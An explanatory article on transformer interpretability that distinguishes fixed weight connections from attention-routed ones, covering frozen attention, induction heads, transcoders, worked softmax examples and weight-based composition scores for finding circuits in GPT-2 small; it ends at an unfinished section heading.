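# Fixed Weight Connections and Attention Routing in Transformer Circuits

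## How a transformer moves and transforms information

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Given a piece of text, the model predicts what comes next. Training adjusts its weights, which are large tables of numbers, until the predictions are good. After that, the weights stay the same for every text the model receives. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer such networks by working out, from the weights and the internal activity, how the model arrives at a given output. Attention heads complicate this work. They carry information from one place in the text to another, and the model computes anew for each text which places exchange information. The influence of one component on another therefore depends partly on the fixed weights and partly on the text. Researchers have several methods for separating the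 two, all of which use the same few pieces of algebra.

### The residual stream and the layers that use it

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with around 50,000 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the rest of the process in a form that later interpretability work builds on. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at each position into logits, one number per vocabulary entry. The higher a token's logit, the higher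 the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so its value at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Anything one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. Because the stream is a sum, any two layers also have an implied direct connection, called a virtual weight, which is the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights.

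A transformer alternates between attention layers and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by an output matrix. The activation function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Because the function is nonlinear, a neuron's response to one more unit of input depends on how much input it already has, so no single matrix can reproduce an MLP layer. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

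Attention layers do the moving between positions. Each consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. For one head, the output at position i is

head_i(x) = Σ_j A_ij(x) · W_OV · x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at a source position j, and the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions. W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. A_ij(x) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, a number between 0 and 1.

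Those shares come from a second calculation. For each pair of positions the head computes an attention score,

s_ij = x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j

where W_QK is the product of its query and key matrices. (Implementations also divide by a constant, which changes nothing here.) The score is a raw measure of how well position i, the query side, matches position j, the key side. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the shares for position i sum to 1. The full set of shares is the attention pattern.

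A candidate's share of the attention pattern depends on the other candidates' scores as well as its own. Suppose position i has three candidates with scores 2, 0 and 0. Their shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the second score rises to 2, the shares become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first candidate loses two fifths of its attention although its own score has not changed. This is why Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, caution that explaining one score does not yet explain the pattern.

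| Symbol | What it is | Same on every text? |
|---|---|---|
| W_E, W_U | Embedding and unembedding | Yes |
| W_OV | What a head writes, given what it attends to | Yes |
| W_QK | How a head scores pairs of positions | Yes |
| MLP input and output matrices | What neurons read and write | Yes |
| x_j | Residual stream at position j | No |
| s_ij | Attention score | No |
| A_ij | Attention pattern after softmax | No |

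The rule for choosing where to attend is fixed after training because W_QK is a trained matrix, but the resulting attention weights vary with the text. In the formula for the head's output, each attention weight multiplies x_j, which also depends on the text, and this product makes the head nonlinear. Many models use rotary embeddings, which modify the query and key transformations according to the tokens' positions. In those models, the attention score also depends on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

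### Features, sparse dictionaries and circuits

Most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes them poor units for describing what passes through the stream. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space found by a sparse dictionary method. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning, such as "this is a surname". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call such methods imperfect but good enough to build on, and note that a feature's label is typically much coarser than its actual pattern of activity.

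A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that finds features. It takes an activation vector h from the model, computes a much longer vector z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc), in which nearly every entry is zero, and reconstructs h as W_dec · z + b_dec. It is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity in z. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. An October 2023 article in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports a large number of interpretable features found in a one-layer transformer with this method. A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not how the next layer transforms that state.

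Transcoders fill that gap for MLP layers. They use the same arithmetic, but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains the motive with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that this feature, just before an MLP, helps to activate another feature just after it. The experiment cannot rule out other texts where the surname feature is active and the later feature is not, because the MLP's nonlinear activation functions lie between the two. A transcoder feature spans the MLP, reading from its input through one fixed vector and writing to its output through another. The dictionaries are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each.

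The substitution is only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When their largest one replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original model or that it got wrong. Even a transcoder that matched the MLP's outputs perfectly could still compute them differently.

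"Circuit" has more than one meaning. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) describes the general sense, which treats the model as a graph of computations and a circuit as a subgraph with a distinct function. Elhage and colleagues also use the word for the two matrix products inside a single head. W_QK is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and W_OV is the OV circuit.

### Running the model twice

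Is it legitimate to study the QK and OV circuits apart, when every real computation uses both? Elhage and colleagues defend the practice with a thought experiment. Take a model with one layer of attention heads, no MLPs and no normalization. Run it on a text and record every head's attention pattern. Then run it again, but throw away the patterns it would compute and insert the recorded ones. In the second run the logits at position i are

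logits_i = W_U · W_E · t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U · W_OV^h · W_E · t_j

where t_j marks which token stands at position j and h runs over the heads. Every A is now a constant, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Each token makes its own contribution and the contributions add up exactly. If someone swaps the token at position j for another, the effect through head h is A^h_ij times the difference between two columns of a fixed matrix. In an ordinary run the same swap would also alter the scores, and through softmax it would alter the weight on every other position as well.

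Attention patterns held at their original values in this way are called frozen attention. The result also holds for deeper attention-only models, because a stack of linear maps is linear. Ordinary transformers remain nonlinear even with frozen attention, because normalization before each layer divides the stream by a factor that depends on the stream itself, and the MLPs are nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the normalization factors too and replace the MLPs with transcoders. On a given text, the input to each feature is then a linear function of the activations of earlier features.

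Elhage and colleagues used fixed attention patterns to measure how much the accuracy of a two-layer attention-only model depends on information that passes through two heads in sequence, with the second copying what the first has written. They ran the model repeatedly with the recorded patterns, replacing the heads' outputs first with zeros and then with saved values. Accuracy depended little on these chains, though they suspected that such chains may matter more in larger models. They noted that the experiment does not measure the effect of one head changing where a later head attends, because the patterns are fixed.

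### The induction head

That other kind of cooperation turned out to be important in the same two-layer models. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A small attention-only model uses two heads to continue this text with "Sally".

The first head, a previous-token head in layer one, attends at every position to the token just before and writes a record of it into the stream. The vector at "Sally" now contains both "Sally" and a mark meaning "the token before this was Aunt". The second head, in layer two, is the induction head. Its QK circuit gives a high score when the query position holds some token X and the key position carries the mark for X. At the final "Aunt", the matching position is "Sally", so it gets the highest attention weight after the softmax. The OV circuit then raises the logit of whatever token the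 head attends to. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restates this in terms of features: the previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), the induction head matches X against prev(X), and its OV circuit turns a feature for the attended token into one that makes the model output that token.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens concerned and their positions, and the vector at "Sally" contains no information yet about what came before. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They also tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Real models are more complicated than the minimal version and have several induction heads. After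 correcting a software error, the researchers reported that two of the induction heads in their model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by the two halves of the mechanism. On a repeated random sequence, the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and its output raises that token's logit. The team studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. For small attention-only models, they call the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning (better prediction as the text goes on) strong and causal, but for large models the evidence for "most" is correlational. The evidence for the mechanism itself is stronger than the evidence for how much of in-context learning it explains.

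With the attention patterns frozen on the Aunt Sally sentence, the logit for "Sally" is high because the induction head copied the earlier "Sally". This explanation is accurate, but it leaves out the first "Aunt", which the prediction also depends on. If that word is changed to "Cousin" while the patterns stay frozen, the prediction should barely change, since the head still attends to "Sally" and copies it. If the model recomputes its patterns, the mark at "Sally" is for "Cousin" and no longer matches the final "Aunt", so the head doesn't copy "Sally". When the induction heads in the two-layer model found no match, they attended to the first token and did nothing.

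"The model copied its answer from token 6" can be true without explaining why the model copied from that token. Ameisen and colleagues traced computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with attention frozen, so their traces did not explain why the model attended to particular tokens. They report that this omission made the result "essentially useless" on many prompts, including induction prompts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* says that researchers lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. Predicting what the model will do with a slightly different text requires knowing the reason, because the edit may change which tokens the model attends to.

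## What makes a connection fixed or routed

Freezing attention on the Aunt Sally sentence leaves the influence of "Sally" on the prediction visible but hides that of the first "Aunt". Stating exactly how the two influences differ requires listing the ways one feature can affect a later one.

### The paths between two features

A source feature with activation a adds a vector d to the residual stream for each unit of activation. A later target feature has an input vector e, and the dot product of e with the stream gives the target's pre-activation, which determines whether and how strongly the target becomes active. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path between two such features.

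On a residual-direct path, the source writes to the stream and the target reads from it at the same position. The contribution to the target's pre-activation is

a · (eᵀ · d)

The number in brackets is the virtual weight. Both vectors are trained parameters, so the virtual weight is the same on every text. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes a different vector to each layer, so its d is the sum of the vectors it writes before the target reads. Two attention heads are connected by three virtual weight matrices, because the second head has separate inputs for its query, key and value.

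On an attention-direct path, one or more heads carry the source's vector to the target. With one head moving it from position j to position i, the contribution is

a · A_ij · (eᵀ · W_OV · d)

With two heads in sequence, passing through position k, it is

a · A²_ik · A¹_kj · (eᵀ · W²_OV · W¹_OV · d)

where the raised numbers label the heads. The brackets still hold a fixed number, also called a virtual weight, but the attention weights now scale it. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head whose pattern and OV circuit are the products of the two originals. The full attention-direct contribution is the sum over all such chains. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between source and target.

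An indirect path runs through other features. If the source feeds a feature m, which feeds the target, the contribution is

a · w_sm · w_mt

where each w is the combined strength of the direct paths between its two features. The formula holds only while m is active.

These three kinds leave out the influence that "Aunt" has on the prediction. A source can change where a head attends, and the head then delivers something different to the target. If the source sits at position j, the key side, it adds a · (x_iᵀ · W_QK · d) to the score s_ij. If it sits at the query position i, it adds a · (dᵀ · W_QK · x_j) to the score of every candidate j. Softmax turns the new scores into a new pattern, and the target changes by

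Σ_j ΔA_ij · (eᵀ · W_OV · x_j)

where ΔA_ij is the change in attention to position j. The sum runs over all the positions the head can attend to, including positions where the source left no trace. What reaches the target through this path may therefore have nothing to do with the source's own content.

Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example when they traced how their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the trace, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each had a clear path to the output, but "National" had almost no influence on it. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which their method freezes.

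| Path | Contribution to the target | What varies per unit of source |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | a · (eᵀ · d) | Nothing, apart from normalization |
| Attention-direct, one head | a · A_ij · (eᵀ · W_OV · d) | The attention weight |
| Indirect | a · w_sm · w_mt | Whether m is active, and any attention weights |
| Through the attention pattern | Σ_j ΔA_ij · (eᵀ · W_OV · x_j) | The query or key it meets, the competing scores, and the content at every position |

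### The routing weights are fixed too

The contrast in this table is about effective strength. A connection is fixed if one unit of source activation contributes the same amount on every input, and routed if that amount depends on the attention pattern. Both kinds involve weights. W_QK is a trained matrix like any other, and a previous-token head has a virtual weight into the key input of an induction head.

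Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, write the effective connection between two heads at one token as a product, c · C, where C is the static virtual weight and c is a number that may differ from token to token. They argue that c gives an ordinary transformer little freedom, because attention determines which tokens a head reads from but not which earlier heads. At most, a head can be disconnected from all earlier heads at once by attending to a sink, a token from which it reads almost nothing.

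Fixed virtual weights limit how precisely attention can route information. Suppose head 1 should pass information to head 5, and head 3 to head 6, but the virtual weights connect both early heads to both late ones. When all four heads are on, head 1 also reaches head 6 and head 3 also reaches head 5. Attention can't remove either unwanted connection without also switching off a wanted one. So attention in a standard transformer can only route information through connections that were fixed during training.

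### Three meanings of "static"

Researchers use "static", "global" and even "virtual weight" for quantities that differ in what they hold constant.

In the strictest sense, a fixed connection is a number computed from parameters alone, such as eᵀ · d. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* calls this the input-invariant part of a connection. When one transcoder feature contributes to another directly through the residual stream, and the target is active, the source's activation is the only factor in the contribution that depends on the text.

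In a looser sense, a connection is fixed if it is linear on one prompt. If researchers freeze the attention patterns, normalization factors and remaining nonlinearities, the derivative of the target with respect to the source is constant, and they can compute it by backpropagating through the frozen model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, calls this derivative the virtual weight. It includes the prompt's attention weights, so it is not a property of the model alone. For example, a path with an OV virtual weight of 0.5 has a local derivative of 0.375 on a prompt where the head gives the source position 75% of its attention, and 0.05 on a prompt where it gives 10%.

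"Static" can also mean averaged over a dataset. Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution as

E[1(a_t > 0) · a_s] · V

where V is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of source and target, E is the average over a dataset, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. A variant, called TWERA, weights each case by how active the target is:

(E[a_t · a_s] / E[a_t]) · V

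Averaging plays down large virtual weights between features that are never active together. It gives a single number per pair of features, like a weight, but that number depends on the choice of texts. Suppose V is 0.5 and the source has activation 2 whenever it is active, always together with the target. The expected residual attribution is 0.1 in a corpus where both are active on 10% of tokens, but 0.001 in one where both are active on 0.1% of tokens. *Circuit Insights* (2025) raises this objection to TWERA, which can diverge considerably from the underlying weights and so is less reliable as a purely weight-based method. Both averages also cover only the residual-direct path.

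*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a similar product for pieces of the weight matrices. The score for two pieces is the inner product of the first piece's write direction and the second's read direction, times an average over the examples and token positions of a corpus. Pairs of query and key pieces need separate treatment for each head, because neither piece reads what the other has written and the two interact only in the attention score.

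### Content and routing effects in one head

One source can act through several of these paths at once, and the effects can have opposite signs. An example with one head and two positions shows how.

A source feature at position 1 has activation a = 2. The head transports 0.5 · a from position 1 to the target, so the fixed weight is 0.5 and the transported value is 1. From position 2 it transports 4, whatever a is. The score for position 1 is (ln 3 / 2) · a, which at a = 2 equals ln 3. The score for position 2 is 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores to 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the target receives

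0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 4 = 1.75

If a is set to 0 and attention is frozen, position 1 contributes nothing, position 2 contributes what it did before, and the target falls to 1.00. If the head recomputes its attention, both scores are 0, each position gets half the attention, and the target rises to 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 4 = 2.00. The source has a positive weight to the target, but with recomputed attention, removing it raises the target because the source was drawing attention away from position 2, which has a larger value.

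There are two attention patterns and two sets of transported values, which can be combined in four ways:

| | Attention 0.75 / 0.25 | Attention 0.50 / 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Transported values 1 and 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| Transported values 0 and 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The content effect is the change down the left column, where attention stays frozen: 1.00 − 1.75 = −0.75. The routing effect is the change along the top row, where the transported values stay at their original level: 2.50 − 1.75 = +0.75. These effects cancel, but the total change is 2.00 − 1.75 = +0.25. The remaining 0.25 is an interaction, which arises because removing the source lowers the value transported from position 1 by 1, and attention weights that loss by 0.75 before it moves but only 0.50 afterward.

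The interaction belongs to neither effect. Removing the content first gives −0.75, and then updating the attention gives +1.00. In the reverse order, updating the attention gives +0.75 and removing the content gives −0.50. The total is +0.25 either way, but the split differs, so anyone who claims that a given share of an effect is "due to routing" needs to state what they held constant.

Derivatives do not get around the problem. With attention recomputed, the derivative of the target with respect to a at a = 2 is

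0.375 − 0.309 ≈ 0.066

The 0.375 is the attention weight times the fixed weight. The −0.309 comes from the change in attention and equals

A_1 · (ln 3 / 2) · (c_1 − c̄) = 0.75 · 0.549 · (1 − 1.75)

where c_1 is the value transported from position 1 and c̄ is the head's current output. Attracting more attention to a position therefore raises the target only if that position supplies more than the head's current average. Extended over the full change of −2, the derivative predicts a change of about −0.13, which has the wrong sign. The prediction is right for small changes. As a falls from 2, the target first dips, to about 1.74 near a = 1.7, and then climbs to 2.00. Under frozen attention the target is linear in a, so there the derivative gives exactly −0.75.

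The effect of removing the source also depends on what else is in the text. If position 2 transported 0 instead of 4, removing the source would lower the target by 0.75. If it transported 3, removal would change nothing, and with any value above 3, removal would raise the target. The source's activation, its weights and the original attention pattern are the same in all these cases.

### Swapping patterns between runs

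In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) made the same kind of combinations in trained looped transformers, which apply one set of layers several times in a row. Their smaller models repeat a two-layer block six times and follow paths on a graph where every node has one successor. The other model, Ouro-2.6B, is a language model that they lightly fine-tuned to work out who holds a letter after a series of transfers.

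One experiment copied an attention pattern from one run into another. In the source run, the model was at node C, and C led to D. In the receiving run, it was at node A, which led to B, and C led to E. If the pattern only determines where the head reads, the model should look up C in the receiving run's graph and answer E. It did so in 77.8% of cases in the small models and 71.1% in Ouro. Copying the head's whole output should instead carry over the answer D, which happened in 80.9% of cases in the small models and 93.8% in Ouro. So an attention pattern can determine where a head reads without carrying over the content it read in the source run.

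In another experiment they trained a linear map that altered the state entering the next loop, so that the small models moved one node further along the path. Then they exchanged attention patterns between runs with and without this steering:

| Accuracy in the small models | Unsteered pattern | Steered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the run unsteered | 39.2% | 61.6% |
| Rest of the run steered | 68.1% | 99.7% |

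The pattern alone adds 22.4 points and the rest alone adds 28.9, but together they add 60.5, about 9 more than the sum of their separate effects. The parallel with the worked example is loose because accuracy, a count of right answers, is not a linear quantity. The exchange also covered only the second layer's heads at the answer position, so "the rest" includes any changes to attention elsewhere. The benefit of the steered pattern varied from model to model.

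The result was far more one-sided in Ouro, where Wu and colleagues patched sixteen selected heads in the fourth loop. Patching steered attention patterns into an otherwise unsteered run gave 248 right answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering. Patching unsteered patterns into a steered run gave no right answers, and neither did transferring only the values. On this task, nearly all of the measured effect went through routing, and an analysis with frozen attention would have missed it.

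### Cases that test the definition

Some heads move information between positions in a way that depends little on the text. If a head gave all its attention to the previous token on every text, A_ij would always be 1 for that token, and the contribution a · (eᵀ · W_OV · d) would be the same each time. This is a fixed connection by the definition, even though it runs through attention. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tend to have a few heads whose attention strongly favors certain relative positions. The weights can produce this pattern when the model represents position with sine waves, because shifting a position by one step is then multiplication by a rotation matrix, which W_QK can undo.

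A head can attend to the previous token in one sentence without being positional. When Kamath and colleagues examined the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", the attention scores came mostly from a match between "first name" features and "title preceding name" features. They had not yet accounted for position, so it may also matter. Determining whether such a connection is fixed requires measuring the attention weight over many texts.

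The strength of a path through an MLP can vary even though attention plays no part in it. Such a path is gated, and is neither fixed nor routed. Suppose an intermediate feature outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and outputs the input itself above that. The source supplies 0.8. If other features supply nothing, the intermediate feature stays off and the source has no effect. If they supply 0.5, the total is 1.3, and removing the source switches the feature off, which lowers its output by 1.3. If they supply 2, removing the source lowers the output by 0.8. The virtual weight from the source to the intermediate feature is the same in all three cases.

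Ameisen and colleagues use addition to show why models need gates of this kind. Suppose a feature should detect a sum of 5 by adding up separate inputs from two numbers. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If both sums that equal 5 give a positive input, at least one of the other two must too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the researchers found features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

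Normalization means that even the residual-direct path is not strictly fixed. A virtual weight of 0.5 acts as 0.25 when normalization divides the stream by 2, and as 0.125 when it divides the stream by 4. Xiao and colleagues prove that this rescaling is the same for everything written at that token, so a connection into a target that is twice as strong as another stays twice as strong. Researchers usually call these connections fixed in this relative sense. The common factor still affects attention, because softmax depends on the size of the scores. If two candidates score 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If normalization halves both scores, it gets 73%.

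Rotary embeddings make the attention score depend on distance, because they rotate each query and key by an angle set by its position. The score becomes

s_ij = x_iᵀ · W_Qᵀ · R(i − j) · W_K · x_j

where R is a rotation determined by the distance between the two tokens. In place of one W_QK there is a family of fixed matrices, one for each distance. A feature's weight into the attention score is still computable from the parameters, but only for a stated distance, and inserting a few words between two tokens can change their score even if the features at both stay the same. Values are not rotated, so the OV circuit remains a single matrix.

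The fixed residual path is a design choice. Xiao and colleagues built a model, LoomFormer, in which each head also selects which earlier heads to read from, separately at every token. The model compresses the outputs of earlier heads into a small memory at each token, and each head uses the current stream to compute instructions for which memory slots to read and write. The virtual weights between heads in this memory are identity matrices, so they contain no information about which head feeds which. If the read and write instructions are held constant, LoomFormer reduces to a standard transformer with ordinary virtual weights. To apply frozen attention to such a model, an analyst would have to freeze these instructions along with the attention patterns.

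## Reading connections from the weights alone

Anyone with the weights of a standard transformer can compute the fixed part of every path before the model processes any text, by multiplying the relevant matrices, and then look for large results. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers to check. In each pair, the later head can use the earlier one's output in three ways.

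### Composition scores between heads

Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for ranking such pairs:

C = ‖B · A‖ / (‖B‖ · ‖A‖)

A is the OV circuit of the earlier head, and B is the matrix through which the later head reads. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head ignores. It rises as the two sets of directions overlap, and cannot exceed 1. There are three kinds of composition, depending on B:

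| Kind | B | What the earlier head can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | W_QK, transposed | What the later head looks for | Inhibition head to mover head |
| Key | W_QK | How well a position matches a later query | Previous-token head to induction head |
| Value | W_OV | What the later head transports | Duplicate-token head to inhibition head |

Query and key composition are connections into a later head's routing, so weight reading is not limited to the paths that carry content.

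The score worked in toy models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) computed it for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to interact, and found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) helps to explain why. It rewrites a matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes along another direction. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions but each head works in only 64, so W_OV and W_QK have 64 components each. *formalizing composition* analyses the composition score in terms of these components. The square of its numerator is

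‖B · A‖² = Σ_k Σ_l (b_k · a_l · (r_kᵀ · w_l))²

where a_l and b_k are singular values, w_l is a direction that A writes, and r_k is a direction that B reads. The sum has 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms. Random directions in 768 dimensions are rarely exactly perpendicular, so nearly every term adds a little, and two unrelated heads score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Now suppose that all the singular values are equal and that one direction written by A coincides exactly with one read by B. The score rises only to about 0.039. If heads communicate through one or two directions, the score for the whole matrices will barely register it.

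### Splitting heads into components

Merullo and colleagues therefore score one component of a head at a time and leave the other head's matrix whole. In the example above, the aligned component would score 0.125 and each of the other 63 would score about 0.036.

They tested the method on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had used path patching and other experiments on the running model to work out which heads GPT-2 small uses for this task. A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first. Inhibition heads read its output and alter the query of a mover head, which then attends less to "John". The mover head copies the name it attends to, usually "Mary".

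Merullo and colleagues label heads by layer and number, and add a third number for the component, so 8.6.2 is component 2 of head 6 in layer 8. Head 8.6 is an inhibition head, and this component composes with mover head 9.9 far more strongly than the head's other 63 components, at 5 standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also have one dominant component each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

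They found no such outliers for key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. This is a serious gap, because induction is the best-understood case of one head changing where another attends. One possible reason is that an inhibition head only has to indicate one of two names, which fits in a single direction, whereas a previous-token head has to record which of some 50,000 tokens came before. That probably takes many directions, so no single component would stand out.

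To check that the components matter, the researchers edited the weights by setting one singular value to zero, then ran the model and measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. They also tested keeping only one component per inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring components, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. The mover head evidently does not read from the direction in which an inhibition head writes most strongly.

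To find out what the channel carries, the researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a scaled copy of its component's output direction, which bypasses that head's attention. Scaling one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The component therefore carries a position in the list of names. Analyzing the weights had located the channel without revealing this meaning. Swapping the signal between minimally different sentences reduced the model's preference for the right name by 97.5% on average, but changed its answer to the other name in only 35% of cases.

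The same channel affects a harder task, in which the model reads a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and has to name the missing object. When the researchers set three inhibition components according to the correct object's position, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. This is evidence that the channel influences which object the model names, but it isn't a practical repair, because choosing the setting requires knowing the answer's position.

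### From a known circuit to a new connection

Merullo and colleagues write that the decomposed score recovers almost the full indirect-object circuit from the weights, without running the model. They start from component 7.9.6, look for earlier heads that compose strongly into it, and then look for later heads it composes into. The heads of the known circuit stand out much more clearly than with the undecomposed score.

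This is a weaker result than discovering the circuit from scratch. The researchers started from a component of a head that earlier experiments had identified as an inhibition head. They also judged by eye which heads stood out, with the right answer marked on the plot, and gave no false positive rate. They acknowledge that they rely heavily on prior knowledge of GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160m, they again began by using path patching to find an inhibition head. They then found signs in the weights of a new link from an induction head into the inhibition head's main component.

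Searching for unknown connections is a better test. The team looked for components that compose strongly with the QK circuit of mover head 9.9 and found four that earlier work had not linked to copying, in heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. Component 8.3.0 composed more strongly with 9.9 than any other component did, including those of the inhibition heads.

The weights alone do not show what head 8.3 does, so the researchers ran the model. They found that the head does not copy tokens itself, since it scored 0% on a copying test on which head 9.9 scored 100%. It does not seem to be an inhibition head either, since removing component 8.3.0 lowered the attention difference on the indirect-object task by less than 0.01. On ordinary web text, it often attended to words that could plausibly come next. The researchers tested this impression on 84 pairs of sentences, such as one mentioning pork and then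 eating, and another mentioning pork and then drinking. The head gave the noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't.

The evidence for the proposed link to 9.9 was weaker. If 8.3.0 directs the mover head to relevant words, adding its output direction to the stream should make 9.9 attend more to the word that 8.3 attends to. With a multiplier of −1000, that attention rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across texts. Some of the inconsistency may come from phrases of several tokens, where 8.3 attends to the last token but 9.9 would have to start copying from the first. Even a large effect would have shown only that 9.9 responds to the direction when it is injected. The interventions therefore support the description of 8.3 as a head that attends to relevant context, but they don't establish whether the model uses the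 connection that led the researchers to 8.3.

A strong connection in the weights can also matter little on a given task. Head 8.3's connection to head 9.9 is the strongest in the weights, but removing it changes almost nothing on the indirect-object task, where 9.9 is central.

Most newer models use rotary embeddings, so they have no single W_QK. Merullo and colleagues therefore could not calculate query and key composition for these models. Rotary embeddings do not affect value composition.

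### Fixed weights between features

A composition score applies to whole heads or their components, which have no labels. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* applies weight reading to features, which often do. For two transcoder features at the same position, the number to read is the virtual weight eᵀ · d. For paths through attention, the method moves the target's input vector backward through the head. The contribution from position j is

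A_ij · ((W_OVᵀ · e)ᵀ · x_j)

The vector W_OVᵀ · e is the direction that would activate the target if it were present at position j and the head attended there. It depends only on the weights. Its dot product with an earlier feature's output vector d is the path's virtual weight.

The same method connects a feature directly to the vocabulary. The product W_Eᵀ · e, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* calls a de-embedding, gives the amount by which each token's embedding would directly excite the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggests, without examining any text on which the feature was active, that it represents surnames, mostly Polish ones.

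For every text, these numbers show whether a path is available and give its sign and gain. If eᵀ · W_OV · d is 0.6, the path can only push the target upward, because attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and transcoder activations are never negative. Before normalization rescales the result, the path adds at most 0.6 per unit of source activation. If a path's virtual weight is close to zero, no attention pattern will make that path strong.

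The weights alone do not show whether the model uses the path. The two features may never occur in the same text, or the head may always attend elsewhere when they do. The target may receive the contribution but stay below its threshold, or another feature may cancel the contribution. The weight's sign also describes only this path, and the source's total effect can have the opposite sign. In the earlier example with two positions, the source had a positive weight to the target, but removing the source raised the target's activation because attention moved.

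A composition score has no sign because a norm is never negative, and it doesn't measure absolute gain because it is divided by the norms of both matrices. A score of 0.125 means that two heads are well aligned, even if both write outputs too small to have much effect on the rest of the model.

### Do the largest weights predict behavior?

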